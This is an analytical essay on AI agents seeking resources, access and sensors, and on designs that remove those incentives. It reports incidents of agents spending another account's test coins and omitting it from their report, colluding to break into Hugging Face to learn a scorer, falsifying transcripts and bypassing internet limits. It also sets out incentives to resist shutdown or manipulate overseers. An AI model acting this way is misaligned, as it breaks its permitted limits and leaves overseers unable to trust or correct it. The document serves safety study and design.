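Mining traffic looks much the same whether a person ordered it or an agent started it unprompted. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack agent whose instructions the security company Symantec captured with a decoy server. The agent's operators had told it to break into other people's systems and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps, without asking a person for approval. Symantec has the prompt, which shows that the operators chose this objective. The evidence that nobody ordered ROME's mining is the researchers' own reading of their prompts and logs.

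Agents have also used far more computing power than an assigned job needed. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator wanted a scan of DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five Amazon servers with 48 processors each, which cost $6,531 in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the work. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that an OpenAI coding agent turned a request to check a user interface into 826 tasks. Both articles come from a small news site, so they are weaker evidence than a developer's own incident report.

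If the DN42 story is accurate, it is the closest of these cases to a program buying itself hardware. But the agent rented the servers for its assigned scan, and it had no spending limit. Its objective may have ignored costs, as in the backup example, which would give it a reason to pay for even a tiny improvement. Or it may have misjudged the size of the job. Neither explanation requires the agent to care about its own operation.

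### Money

A program on a rented server would usually have to pay for its electricity. An OpenAI agent had to pay a different kind of charge on 26 June 2026, while a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was in training. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the agent had to publish some code on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Publishing requires a fee in test coins, which have no value outside testing. OpenAI had given the agent no coins and no permission to spend anyone else's. The agent found an account that wasn't its own, paid the fee from it, and left this out of its final report.

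Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes reasoning in which the agent asked whether using the coins was ethical and decided that they were "effectively abandoned". The agent recognised that it lacked a resource its task depended on, and obtained it. Neither article describes it building up a reserve for later, as one would expect from an instrumental goal with a short horizon. The bird counter could treat an overdue hosting bill the same way. But the fee directly blocked the agent's assigned task, whereas an agent has to look further ahead to see that an unpaid electricity bill will eventually stop its work.

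Some developers want agents to earn the cost of their own servers. The Automaton project (2026) attempts this, but claims about what its agents have earned or decided are best treated as unverified. Cryptocurrency makes such designs easier to imagine because it gives agents what Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) calls "a pathway into the economy".

A designer who tells an agent to cover its server costs or be switched off supplies both the objective and the link between money and continued operation. The agent adds only a method of earning. Its success would show that it can make money, but not that it would have recognised the need without being told. Masumori and Ikegami's agents were likewise told in the rules that they needed energy. A better test would give an agent some other objective, such as counting birds, and leave an unpaid hosting bill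 among its files and too little money in its account. If it then offered its bird counts for sale, it would have worked out for itself that it needed money to keep running.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

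METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained, among other things, login credentials, the ability to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some private data.

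Accounts of the agents' purpose differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI also says that looking up solutions was a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI brings these accounts closer together by adding that most agents already had the correct flag. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. Details about the scorer could therefore have been much more useful to them than another copy of the flag.

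The scorer that OpenAI used made no such check, and METR thinks the flags the agents already had would have passed. An accurate look at the scorer would therefore have changed what the agents did, which is what makes information valuable. They never got one, and OpenAI reports that the whole effort didn't improve their scores.

The agents seem to have sought this information to help with their tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If learning about their surroundings had been a final goal, agents with easy tasks would have had the same reason to explore. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to come across a message board.

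METR also describes two things the agents built that resemble sensors more closely than the intrusion does. The first was a software "trip-wire" that sent information to the board after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, a stage of the scoring that no agent could observe for itself. The second was a monitoring system that alerted the board when waves of resets hit the agents' working environments, much as a bird counter might monitor power cuts. But METR found that other agents tried to cause resets to erase a record of what they had done, so how agents treated an interruption depended on what they were trying to achieve.

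Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their tasks, and a number of them crashed or ended their runs while sending the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Ring and Orseau's survival agent would have refused to volunteer. Agents that expected to fail anyway gave up little by agreeing, so their choice is consistent with an objective of passing the test or helping the group. It is evidence that these models did not value their own continued operation above everything else.

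OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might help the group. This is the closest these incidents come to instrumental convergence, because agents with different assignments pursued the same resources. However, the assignments were all of one kind, and METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents ran on the same model. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and testing the limits of tools. The agents may therefore have been partly repeating behaviour reinforced in training.

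### A question to an outside chatbot

On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI agent looked for a new source of information during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report at length. The agent's task was to use biographical details and other clues to find information about a person who had published a blog post. It had a search tool and a stored copy of the web, but no permission to use the live internet.

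The search tool returned unrelated results, and the agent failed to reach other search engines. It then guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's questions for the answer, without success. It tested its network access and found a way to contact a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions. It asked a question about France and received the answer "The capital of France is Paris." It then sent 18 more questions, 14 containing clues from the task and 4 asking for ways to reach the web.

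This resembles acquiring a sensor in several respects. The agent recognised that its existing source was inadequate, found another, and checked it with an easy question before relying on it, as a technician might test a new thermometer in ice water. Some of its later questions were attempts to open further channels through the new one.

The chatbot only gave the agent more text from another source, though, and the agent could already read text, so it didn't gain a new kind of perception. In Cariani's terms, this is closest to an added front end. The bird counter would do much the same if it emailed the warden of the next lake to ask how many swans had left that morning. A microphone would be a bigger change, because it would let the program detect sound, which none of its present inputs carry.

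Training doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour either. OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, so this run shouldn't have encouraged it, although earlier training might have. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

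Other agents have sought access in similar circumstances. OpenAI describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies while looking for a way into a simulated network. It did this without being told to, but nobody had explained how it was allowed to use the internet. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four more incidents, in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to break into government and university websites. The agents in all these cases had another task, and they seem to have sought access in order to do it.

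### Sensors and electricity that nobody asked for

No AI system in these incidents bought or built a physical sensor, or secured electricity, without being asked. The strength of this evidence depends on how many agents have had the chance. An agent needs money and a delivery address to buy a camera, and a body or a person's help to install it. Most of these agents had none of these things. They were also working on text and code, so a camera wouldn't have helped them.

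Suppose 1,000 agents have had both an account and a delivery address, and a new sensor would have helped a tenth of them. Suppose also that 5 percent of those would buy one unasked, that somebody notices half of the purchases, and that a fifth of the noticed cases become public. The expected number of public cases is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

If the purchases are independent, there is a 61 percent chance of no public case. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that agents have this tendency should lower that estimate only to 38 percent if no case appears. With 100,000 such agents, we would expect 50 public cases, and their absence would be strong evidence against the tendency. The numbers are invented, but the absence of public cases is weak evidence until many more agents have had the opportunity.

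Attempts to secure electricity might also go unrecognised. Server rental includes electricity, so the DN42 agent paid to power 240 processors without needing to consider electricity separately. If the bird counter moved to a data centre with better generators, its owner would see only a change of hosting company.

### Which incidents become public

The factors for noticing and publishing in that calculation could be small. OpenAI discovered the test-coin case on 25 September, three months after it happened. Its agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July. Developers may also not publish what they notice. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the case became public that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), no US legislation requires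 OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI's view that the industry has no standard for reporting them. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, which could be because its agents misbehave more often or because OpenAI and the journalists covering it publish more.

Public incident reports rarely include the number of runs in which nothing happened. The researchers who built ROME mention violations in multiple runs, but not how many runs had none. We can estimate a rough rate for the Hugging Face case, because METR states that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6 percent used the message board and 3.5 percent, or 700 agents, joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether we count every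 agent or only those that had found the board. The agents were also persuading one another, so the 700 participants did not decide independently.

Motives are harder to establish than actions. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

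Even complete logs would record only what the agents did and wrote. To test METR's explanation, someone could run the same model again and tell some of the agents exactly how the scorer works. If those agents still broke into outside systems, curiosity about the scorer couldn't have been the main reason. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

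## What this implies for the design of AI systems

The OpenAI agent that paid a fee with somebody else's test coins had a reason to get the coins and a way to reach them. A designer can remove the reason by changing the objective so that the program gains nothing from more electricity or another sensor. Alternatively, the designer can keep the objective and restrict what the program can do. Both approaches have drawbacks for the owner. For example, a bird counter with no reason to protect its power supply also has no reason to report a failing battery.

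### Incentive diagrams

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe a way to look for such reasons before anyone builds the program. The designer draws a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. One variable is the program's decision and at least one is its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the program observes that variable before it decides.

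Suppose the bird counter makes one decision each evening, which covers both the number it publishes and whether its server runs on the mains or a battery until then. The warden has put up a camera by the reeds but hasn't connected it to the program. The diagram has these arrows:

- Birds on open water → shore camera's picture → decision
- Birds on open water → score
- Birds in the reeds → reed camera's picture
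- Birds in the reeds → score
- Mains supply → server running → score
- Decision → server running
- Decision → score

To test whether observing a variable could help, the designer adds an arrow from that variable to the decision, then looks for an unblocked route from the variable to the score, following arrows in either direction. The decision, or any variable the program observes, blocks a route that passes through it. But if two arrows on the route both point into a variable, that variable blocks the route unless the program observes it or one of its effects.

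The reed camera's picture passes because it has a route back to the birds in the reeds and from there to the score. The mains supply also passes because it affects whether the server will run, and a program that knew of a power cut could switch to the battery. A second copy of the shore picture would fail because its only route to the score goes through the picture the program already has.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a path of forward arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

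| Variable | Could observing it help? | Could the program gain by controlling it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reed camera's picture | Yes | No, because its decision doesn't affect the picture |
| Mains supply | Yes | No, because its decision doesn't affect the mains |
| Server running | The test doesn't apply, because the decision comes first | Yes, by switching to the battery |

The program would benefit from a steady electricity supply even if somebody else maintained it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes an older measure of this benefit, the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control a variable. But that measure also counts variables the agent can't influence, which should be excluded when predicting what the agent will do.

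If the owner gives the program a bank account, the answers change, even though the objective stays the same. The designer can treat the purchase as the decision and assume a fixed rule for choosing the number later. Buying a connection for the reed camera then affects the picture the program receives, which affects the published number and the score. Paying the electricity bill affects the mains supply, which affects whether the server runs. Both variables therefore pass the control test.

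Everitt and colleagues prove that if a variable fails a test, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If the variable passes, some numbers would create the incentive, but the real ones may not. The irrigation program's weather sensor, for example, passes even when dry weeks are so rare that no forecast would change the decision. The diagrams also can't show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know the causal relationships to draw them correctly. For example, a designer who forgets that the program can email the data centre's staff will leave out an arrow.

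A designer can also use the diagram to find a better objective. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more predictably. The researchers suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then gains no reward from changing the user's opinions, but still has an incentive to pick posts the user would like.

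The bird counter's designer could do something similar by saving each day's pictures on another machine and scoring the counts that the program's code produces there. A power cut at the program's own server would then no longer lower its score, so it would lose its reason to protect the power supply. It would also have no reason to prevent the public from going a week without a count, so the owner would have to look after the server.

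### Short horizons and closed episodes

A program whose objective covers only tonight's count need not secure electricity for next month, but with an internet connection it may still be able to do a lot before midnight. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore combine a short horizon with a locked room. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is, like AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run.

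BoMAI works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and chooses actions only to maximise the reward in the current episode. It displays text on a screen, and a human operator in the same room replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, every remaining step gets a reward of 0 before the door opens. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the rewards it acts to maximise are already fixed.

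Suppose the bird counter worked this way. Each evening the warden would lock himself in with it, type in his notes from the lake, and mark the count before leaving. The program would have no reason to make a harmful request, such as persuading him to install a generator the next day, because the episode would have ended by then. For the same reason, it would have no reason to make a useful request, such as asking for a second camera.

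The diagram for BoMAI has no path from its actions through the outside world to the current episode's reward. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because the agent acts on a learned model of the world, which may be wrong. BoMAI might learn a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally contains. As long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory, this model would fit all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one. It would also give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changed the memory.

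Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use to make such models less likely. A model that needs ℓ memory cells to predict what happens during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. A model can compute outside events after the episode, when it can use unlimited memory without penalty.

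They prove two main results:

- BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses its actions in some episodes, which become rarer as BoMAI learns.
- As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually uses only models in which its reward doesn't depend on effects it has on the outside world during the episode.

The second result assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that breaks this condition uses more memory than the true model. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared ten programs for simulated control tasks and found that larger environments tended to go with larger neural networks. This comparison does not directly test the assumption, which is about two models of the same room.

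The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that no information leaves the room during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that might meet the second condition. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. They assume the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes, and they check whether he could signal by blocking neutrinos. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build the room.

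The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that BoMAI would be safe while it is still learning. Even a working BoMAI would have a reason to give answers that convince the operator, who may not be able to tell if they are wrong. It could also threaten the operator to get a higher reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a limited danger because the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. The guarantee does not cover a design that uses BoMAI's short episodes but leaves the program online.

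### Limited objectives and resource budgets

A designer who wants the program to work in the ordinary world can limit how much it is supposed to achieve. *Chaining the evil genie* considers an AI that has a paperclip factory and whose goal is to build exactly one paperclip. Taking over the world would add nothing to its utility, so it should use the machine in front of it if that is the easier way to get the paperclip. A bird-counting program whose goal is to publish one count tonight would have a similarly limited reason to acquire resources.

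However, the program can never be quite certain that it has finished. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* calls this the over-verification problem and quotes Bostrom's version, in which an AI keeps building because it may have hallucinated its paperclips. Suppose the bird counter thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that its count didn't reach the website, and each check halves that doubt by finding and repairing any fault. The first check is worth 0.0005 of a count, the second 0.00025, and so on, but every check is worth something. If checking sacrifices nothing, the program should keep checking and might rent more servers to do it. If each check sacrifices 0.0001 of a count, it should stop after three.

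*The advantage of not being open-ended* recommends giving each task a fixed budget of time or another resource, and a test of completion that the computer can always carry out within that budget. The owner might give the bird counter one hour and one kilowatt-hour, and define success as a single confirmation from the website. In the essay's analogy, how long a woodcutter should sharpen an axe depends on how many trees there are to cut. Similarly, a program with one hour for one count has little time to make up for the effort of improving its tools. If the owner renews the budget every night and the program's objective covers all future nights, improving them becomes worthwhile again.

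A program with an electricity budget would still benefit from having more electricity. In *Foresight Vision Talk*, Omohundro (2007) expects a system to consider theft and fraud unless its designers define the proper ways of getting resources and build in property rights. A bird-counting program with a budget of one kilowatt-hour might use a neighbour's computer if the rule covers only its own server. Discussing limits on self-improvement, Omohundro (2008) also warns that there are endless ways around internal restrictions "unless they are formulated extremely carefully". A badly worded budget has the same weakness. The budget should therefore count all electricity used on the program's behalf, whoever pays for it, and the objective itself should penalise going over.

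### Building in stages

Tight limits also make a program less useful, so Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, proposes starting with limited systems and using them to design freer ones. He compares this to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. Ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the form once the arch could support itself. In his plan, the early AI systems would model human values and help prove that their less limited successors were safe.

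*Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) describes building AI systems in stages. The first systems, S₁, have proven safety properties and run on ordinary hardware. People use them to design better hardware and a second generation, S₂, with fewer constraints but stronger guarantees. They then use S₂ to design S₃, and so on.

The first version of the bird counter might have one server, one camera and no account, and shut itself down every night. After a year, it could help its designers specify a version that is allowed to spend up to 50 euros a month on equipment. They would run that version only after proving that it could not exceed the limit or change the code that enforces it.

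The proof would be about a formal model of the program and its hardware. *Design Principles for Safe AGI* acknowledges that a proof is only as good as that model, and that engineers didn't design today's hardware to be modelled accurately. Layzell's circuits, which unexpectedly used nearby PCs and laboratory equipment, show how much a hardware model can leave out. The designers also have to express what they want to prove as a formula, which is fairly easy for "spends no more than 50 euros" but much harder for "buys only equipment the warden would approve of".

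### Accepting shutdown

A limited program may still have a reason to ignore a request to shut down. Using causal diagrams, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to respond to a variable only if that variable affects the decision through an observation that could help the agent. If the bird counter has a fixed objective, the warden's request carries no information about the number of birds, so ignoring it serves that objective at least as well as obeying it. Designers have proposed changing how the program values a shutdown, what it can learn from the request, or which outcomes it compares.

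**Utility indifference**, which Armstrong proposed, changes the value of being shut down. The designer adds a reward to the utility function, which the program receives if somebody presses the shutdown button. The reward equals what the program would have expected to gain without the press. If the bird counter's future counts are worth 75 and being off is worth 0, the reward is 75, and the program has no reason to prevent or encourage the press.

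The program also has no reason to repair a broken button. The dawn photographs can illustrate another problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. Suppose that on days when the button is pressed, the program receives the expected score for days without a press. This is normally 0.76. If the program arranges for the warden to press the button whenever there is fog, all the days without a press are clear and score 1. The program then receives 1 on foggy days too, so it gains an average of 0.24 a day by getting itself switched off in fog.

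**Uncertainty about the objective** gives the program something to learn from the warden. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot doesn't know the utility u of an action it is considering. It can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If the person knows u and chooses rationally, letting the person decide is worth

E[max(u, 0)]

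Letting the person decide is worth at least as much to the system as acting at once, which is worth E[u], or switching off, which is worth 0. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the person's decision as an observation that the system loses no utility by waiting for.

Suppose the bird counter is deciding whether to fly a drone over the reeds. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the warden would value the flight at 10, and a 20 percent chance that the flight would do damage and be valued at −20. Flying without asking has an expected value of 4, and letting a perfectly informed warden decide has an expected value of 8. If the warden makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the flight is good or harmful, asking is worth 8 − 12p, so the program should ask as long as p is below a third. But if its estimate that the flight is good rises to 98 percent, it should ask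 only if the warden errs less than about 4 percent of the time.

The program therefore defers less as it becomes more confident. Yudkowsky objected that a program that had learned everything it could about its objective would have no further reason to defer. That would be harmless if it had learned correctly. In 2018, Ryan Carey showed that the argument for deference can fail if the designers give the program the wrong prior probabilities or leave the true objective off its list of candidates. If none of the bird counter's candidate objectives gives any weight to frightened ducks, it may confidently fly the drone and treat the warden's "stop" as a mistake.

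A program with **incomplete preferences** doesn't rank some outcomes against each other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Over five days, a bird counter trained this way would prefer five good counts to four. But it would have no preference between five good counts in five days and nine in ten days. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer future if it contained one more good count, while Thornley's agent would still have no preference. With some further conditions on how it chooses, the agent won't give anything up to make a longer future more likely.

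The same feature affects whether the program secures electricity. If a power cut would end the bird counter's run for good, a backup battery mainly makes longer runs more likely, so the program wouldn't spend anything on one. An owner who uses this design to keep the program from resisting shutdown has to buy the battery. The proposal also depends on training reliably producing these unusual preferences, and on the program keeping them when it rewrites itself.

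In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calculates how much a program with none of these features loses from human override. Clark analyzes the program's incentives and does not propose a design in which it learns to accept the loss. The analysis assumes that the program treats its objective as settled and doesn't expect people to correct its mistakes. Under these assumptions, the possibility of an override lowers the expected value of almost any goal. If a bird counter has 75 still to gain and there is a 10 percent chance that the warden will permanently switch it off, its expected gain falls by 7.5. It could reduce the risk by complying, becoming hard to replace, influencing the warden or removing his ability to intervene. Its choice depends on what it would have to give up for each.

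Clark concludes that designers should make overrides hard to evade and limit how much a system loses by accepting them. If the bird counter saves its work and the warden never stops it for more than a day, a 10 percent chance of an override loses it at most 0.1 days of counting on average. Almost any method of avoiding the override would lose more counting time than it saved.

A benevolent objective may not stop a program from manipulating the people who can override it. Suppose its objective is the total welfare of 1,000 people, and ten of them can override it. Manipulating those ten would reduce the total by at most 1 percent, even if it ruined their lives. If removing the risk of an override would recover 10 percent of the total, manipulation would serve the objective. By Clark's calculation, at least 100 of the 1,000 people would have to share the power to override before this stopped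 being true. The calculation assumes that total welfare is the sum of each person's welfare and that manipulation harms only the people manipulated. Clark considers the assumption about correction the most important. A program that expects people to catch its mistakes has its own reason to keep them in control, and Clark accepts that under the off-switch conditions, a program uncertain of its objective would prefer to defer.

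Most of the evidence for these proposals is mathematical. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delayed the end of the run. They reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose between short and long runs almost at random. The training method can therefore work on very simple agents, but these agents had no code to rewrite and didn't know what a shutdown was. Clark's pre-registered test concerns whether current AI systems can work out his argument from its premises, not whether they would act on it. Palisade's shutdown experiments measured behaviour, but in models trained in the usual way, so they don't test any of these designs.

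### Who may buy, attach and start things

Permissions work on the program's means instead of its reasons, so an owner can use them without knowing exactly what objective the program has. In a causal diagram, a permission that holds removes an arrow from the decision. The owner of the bird counter might use these rules:

| Action | Who decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the existing server | The program, up to a monthly limit | The hosting company's usage cap |
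| Start another server | The owner | The program's login can't create servers |
| Buy hardware | The owner, after a request | The program has no payment details |
| Attach a device | The warden | A locked cabinet, and a server that ignores unknown devices |
| Use old recordings for a new purpose | The owner | A separate system that controls access to the recordings |

Rules for a self-modifying program should be enforced outside the code it can edit. It could delete a spending limit in its own files, but it can't delete one at the bank unless it has the password. The agent that rented five large Amazon servers to scan a hobby network had no such limit.

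The rule about old recordings covers senses the program could gain with code alone, for example by learning to recognise voices in a year of microphone recordings.

Restricting the program's permissions doesn't remove its reason to acquire things, so it may look for a way around the restrictions, as the OpenAI agent did when it contacted a public chatbot. The owner therefore needs logs that the program can't alter, and should also reduce the program's reason to evade the restrictions. Supplying reliable electricity is a cheap way to do that.

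Too many requests can also weaken the rules. If the bird counter asks the warden to approve 40 small actions a day, he will probably stop reading them. It is safer to let the program make minor, reversible choices by itself, such as changing when it takes pictures, and ask him only about purchases and new devices.

### How a program can ask for a sensor

A request for a sensor can be reasonable. The bird counter's owner wants accurate counts, and the program may have the best evidence of which birds it is missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first request for help with the office robot's failed charger was useful in the same way. An owner who treated every request as a sign of ambition would lose this information and give the program an incentive to solve such problems without asking.

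A good request contains enough detail for the owner to refuse it for a specific reason. The bird counter might send the following:

- What it can't observe now: birds behind the reeds.
- What it would do differently: add those birds to the published count, instead of a fixed estimate.
- Expected benefit: an average score of 0.80 a day instead of 0.76, worth about 4 perfect counts from tomorrow onwards with γ at 0.99.
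- Cost: a camera and its electricity, equivalent to 3 perfect counts.
- Cheaper alternatives: moving the shore camera, or asking the warden to count the reeds once a week.
- What else the camera would record: a footpath and part of the car park.
- When to remove it: after a month, if the counts haven't improved.

The program has a reason to make its request persuasive as well as accurate. The request affects the warden's opinion, which affects whether the program gets the camera, which affects its score. The warden's opinion therefore meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, as the user's opinion did for the recommender system. Better information could lead the program to give an honest account, or to learn which arguments work on this warden.

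The owner can reduce this problem by relying less on the argument. The warden could lend the program a camera for two weeks and count the birds from a boat on five of those days. He would compare his counts with the program's counts with and without the camera. The program shouldn't know which days he will choose, since it could make a special effort on those days or deliberately do badly without the camera. This trial takes more work than reading a request, so it makes sense for a permanent camera but not for a new lens cloth.

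### Sensors that observe people

The reed camera would photograph walkers on the footpath. Unless the designer includes them in the objective, the program's request won't account for their privacy. The owner has to consider their privacy separately and may refuse a sensor that would clearly improve the counts.

The observation test can help find less obvious risks. For example, a walker's identity can be relevant to the number of birds. Suppose one visitor brings a dog every morning at seven and the dog drives the ducks into the reeds. The visitor's movements then carry information about where the ducks are, so the program has a reason to recognise him and learn his routine, even though nobody asked it to track people. Everitt and colleagues find a similar effect in a system that predicts students' grades. The system never receives a student's race, but it has an incentive to respond to race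 indirectly, because race affects which high school the student attended and the school helps predict the grade.

Their remedy is to remove the program's access to the high school. The equivalent at the lake would be to remove the camera, but a less precise sensor may be enough. A small computer inside the camera could send only the number of birds and a signal that somebody is on the path, then delete the picture. The program could still allow for disturbed ducks without knowing who disturbed them. The program must not be able to reprogram this computer, or it could start collecting the full pictures again.

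Omohundro suggests that detecting dangerous AI systems early could require pervasive surveillance of people, which society would have to balance against freedom. He hopes that intelligent systems could detect only precisely specified dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private. A rule for recognising dangerous behaviour would be far harder to write than the bird camera's rule, "send only the number of birds", which is simple to check. A monitor that watched for anything suspicious would also have to examine a great deal of harmless activity.
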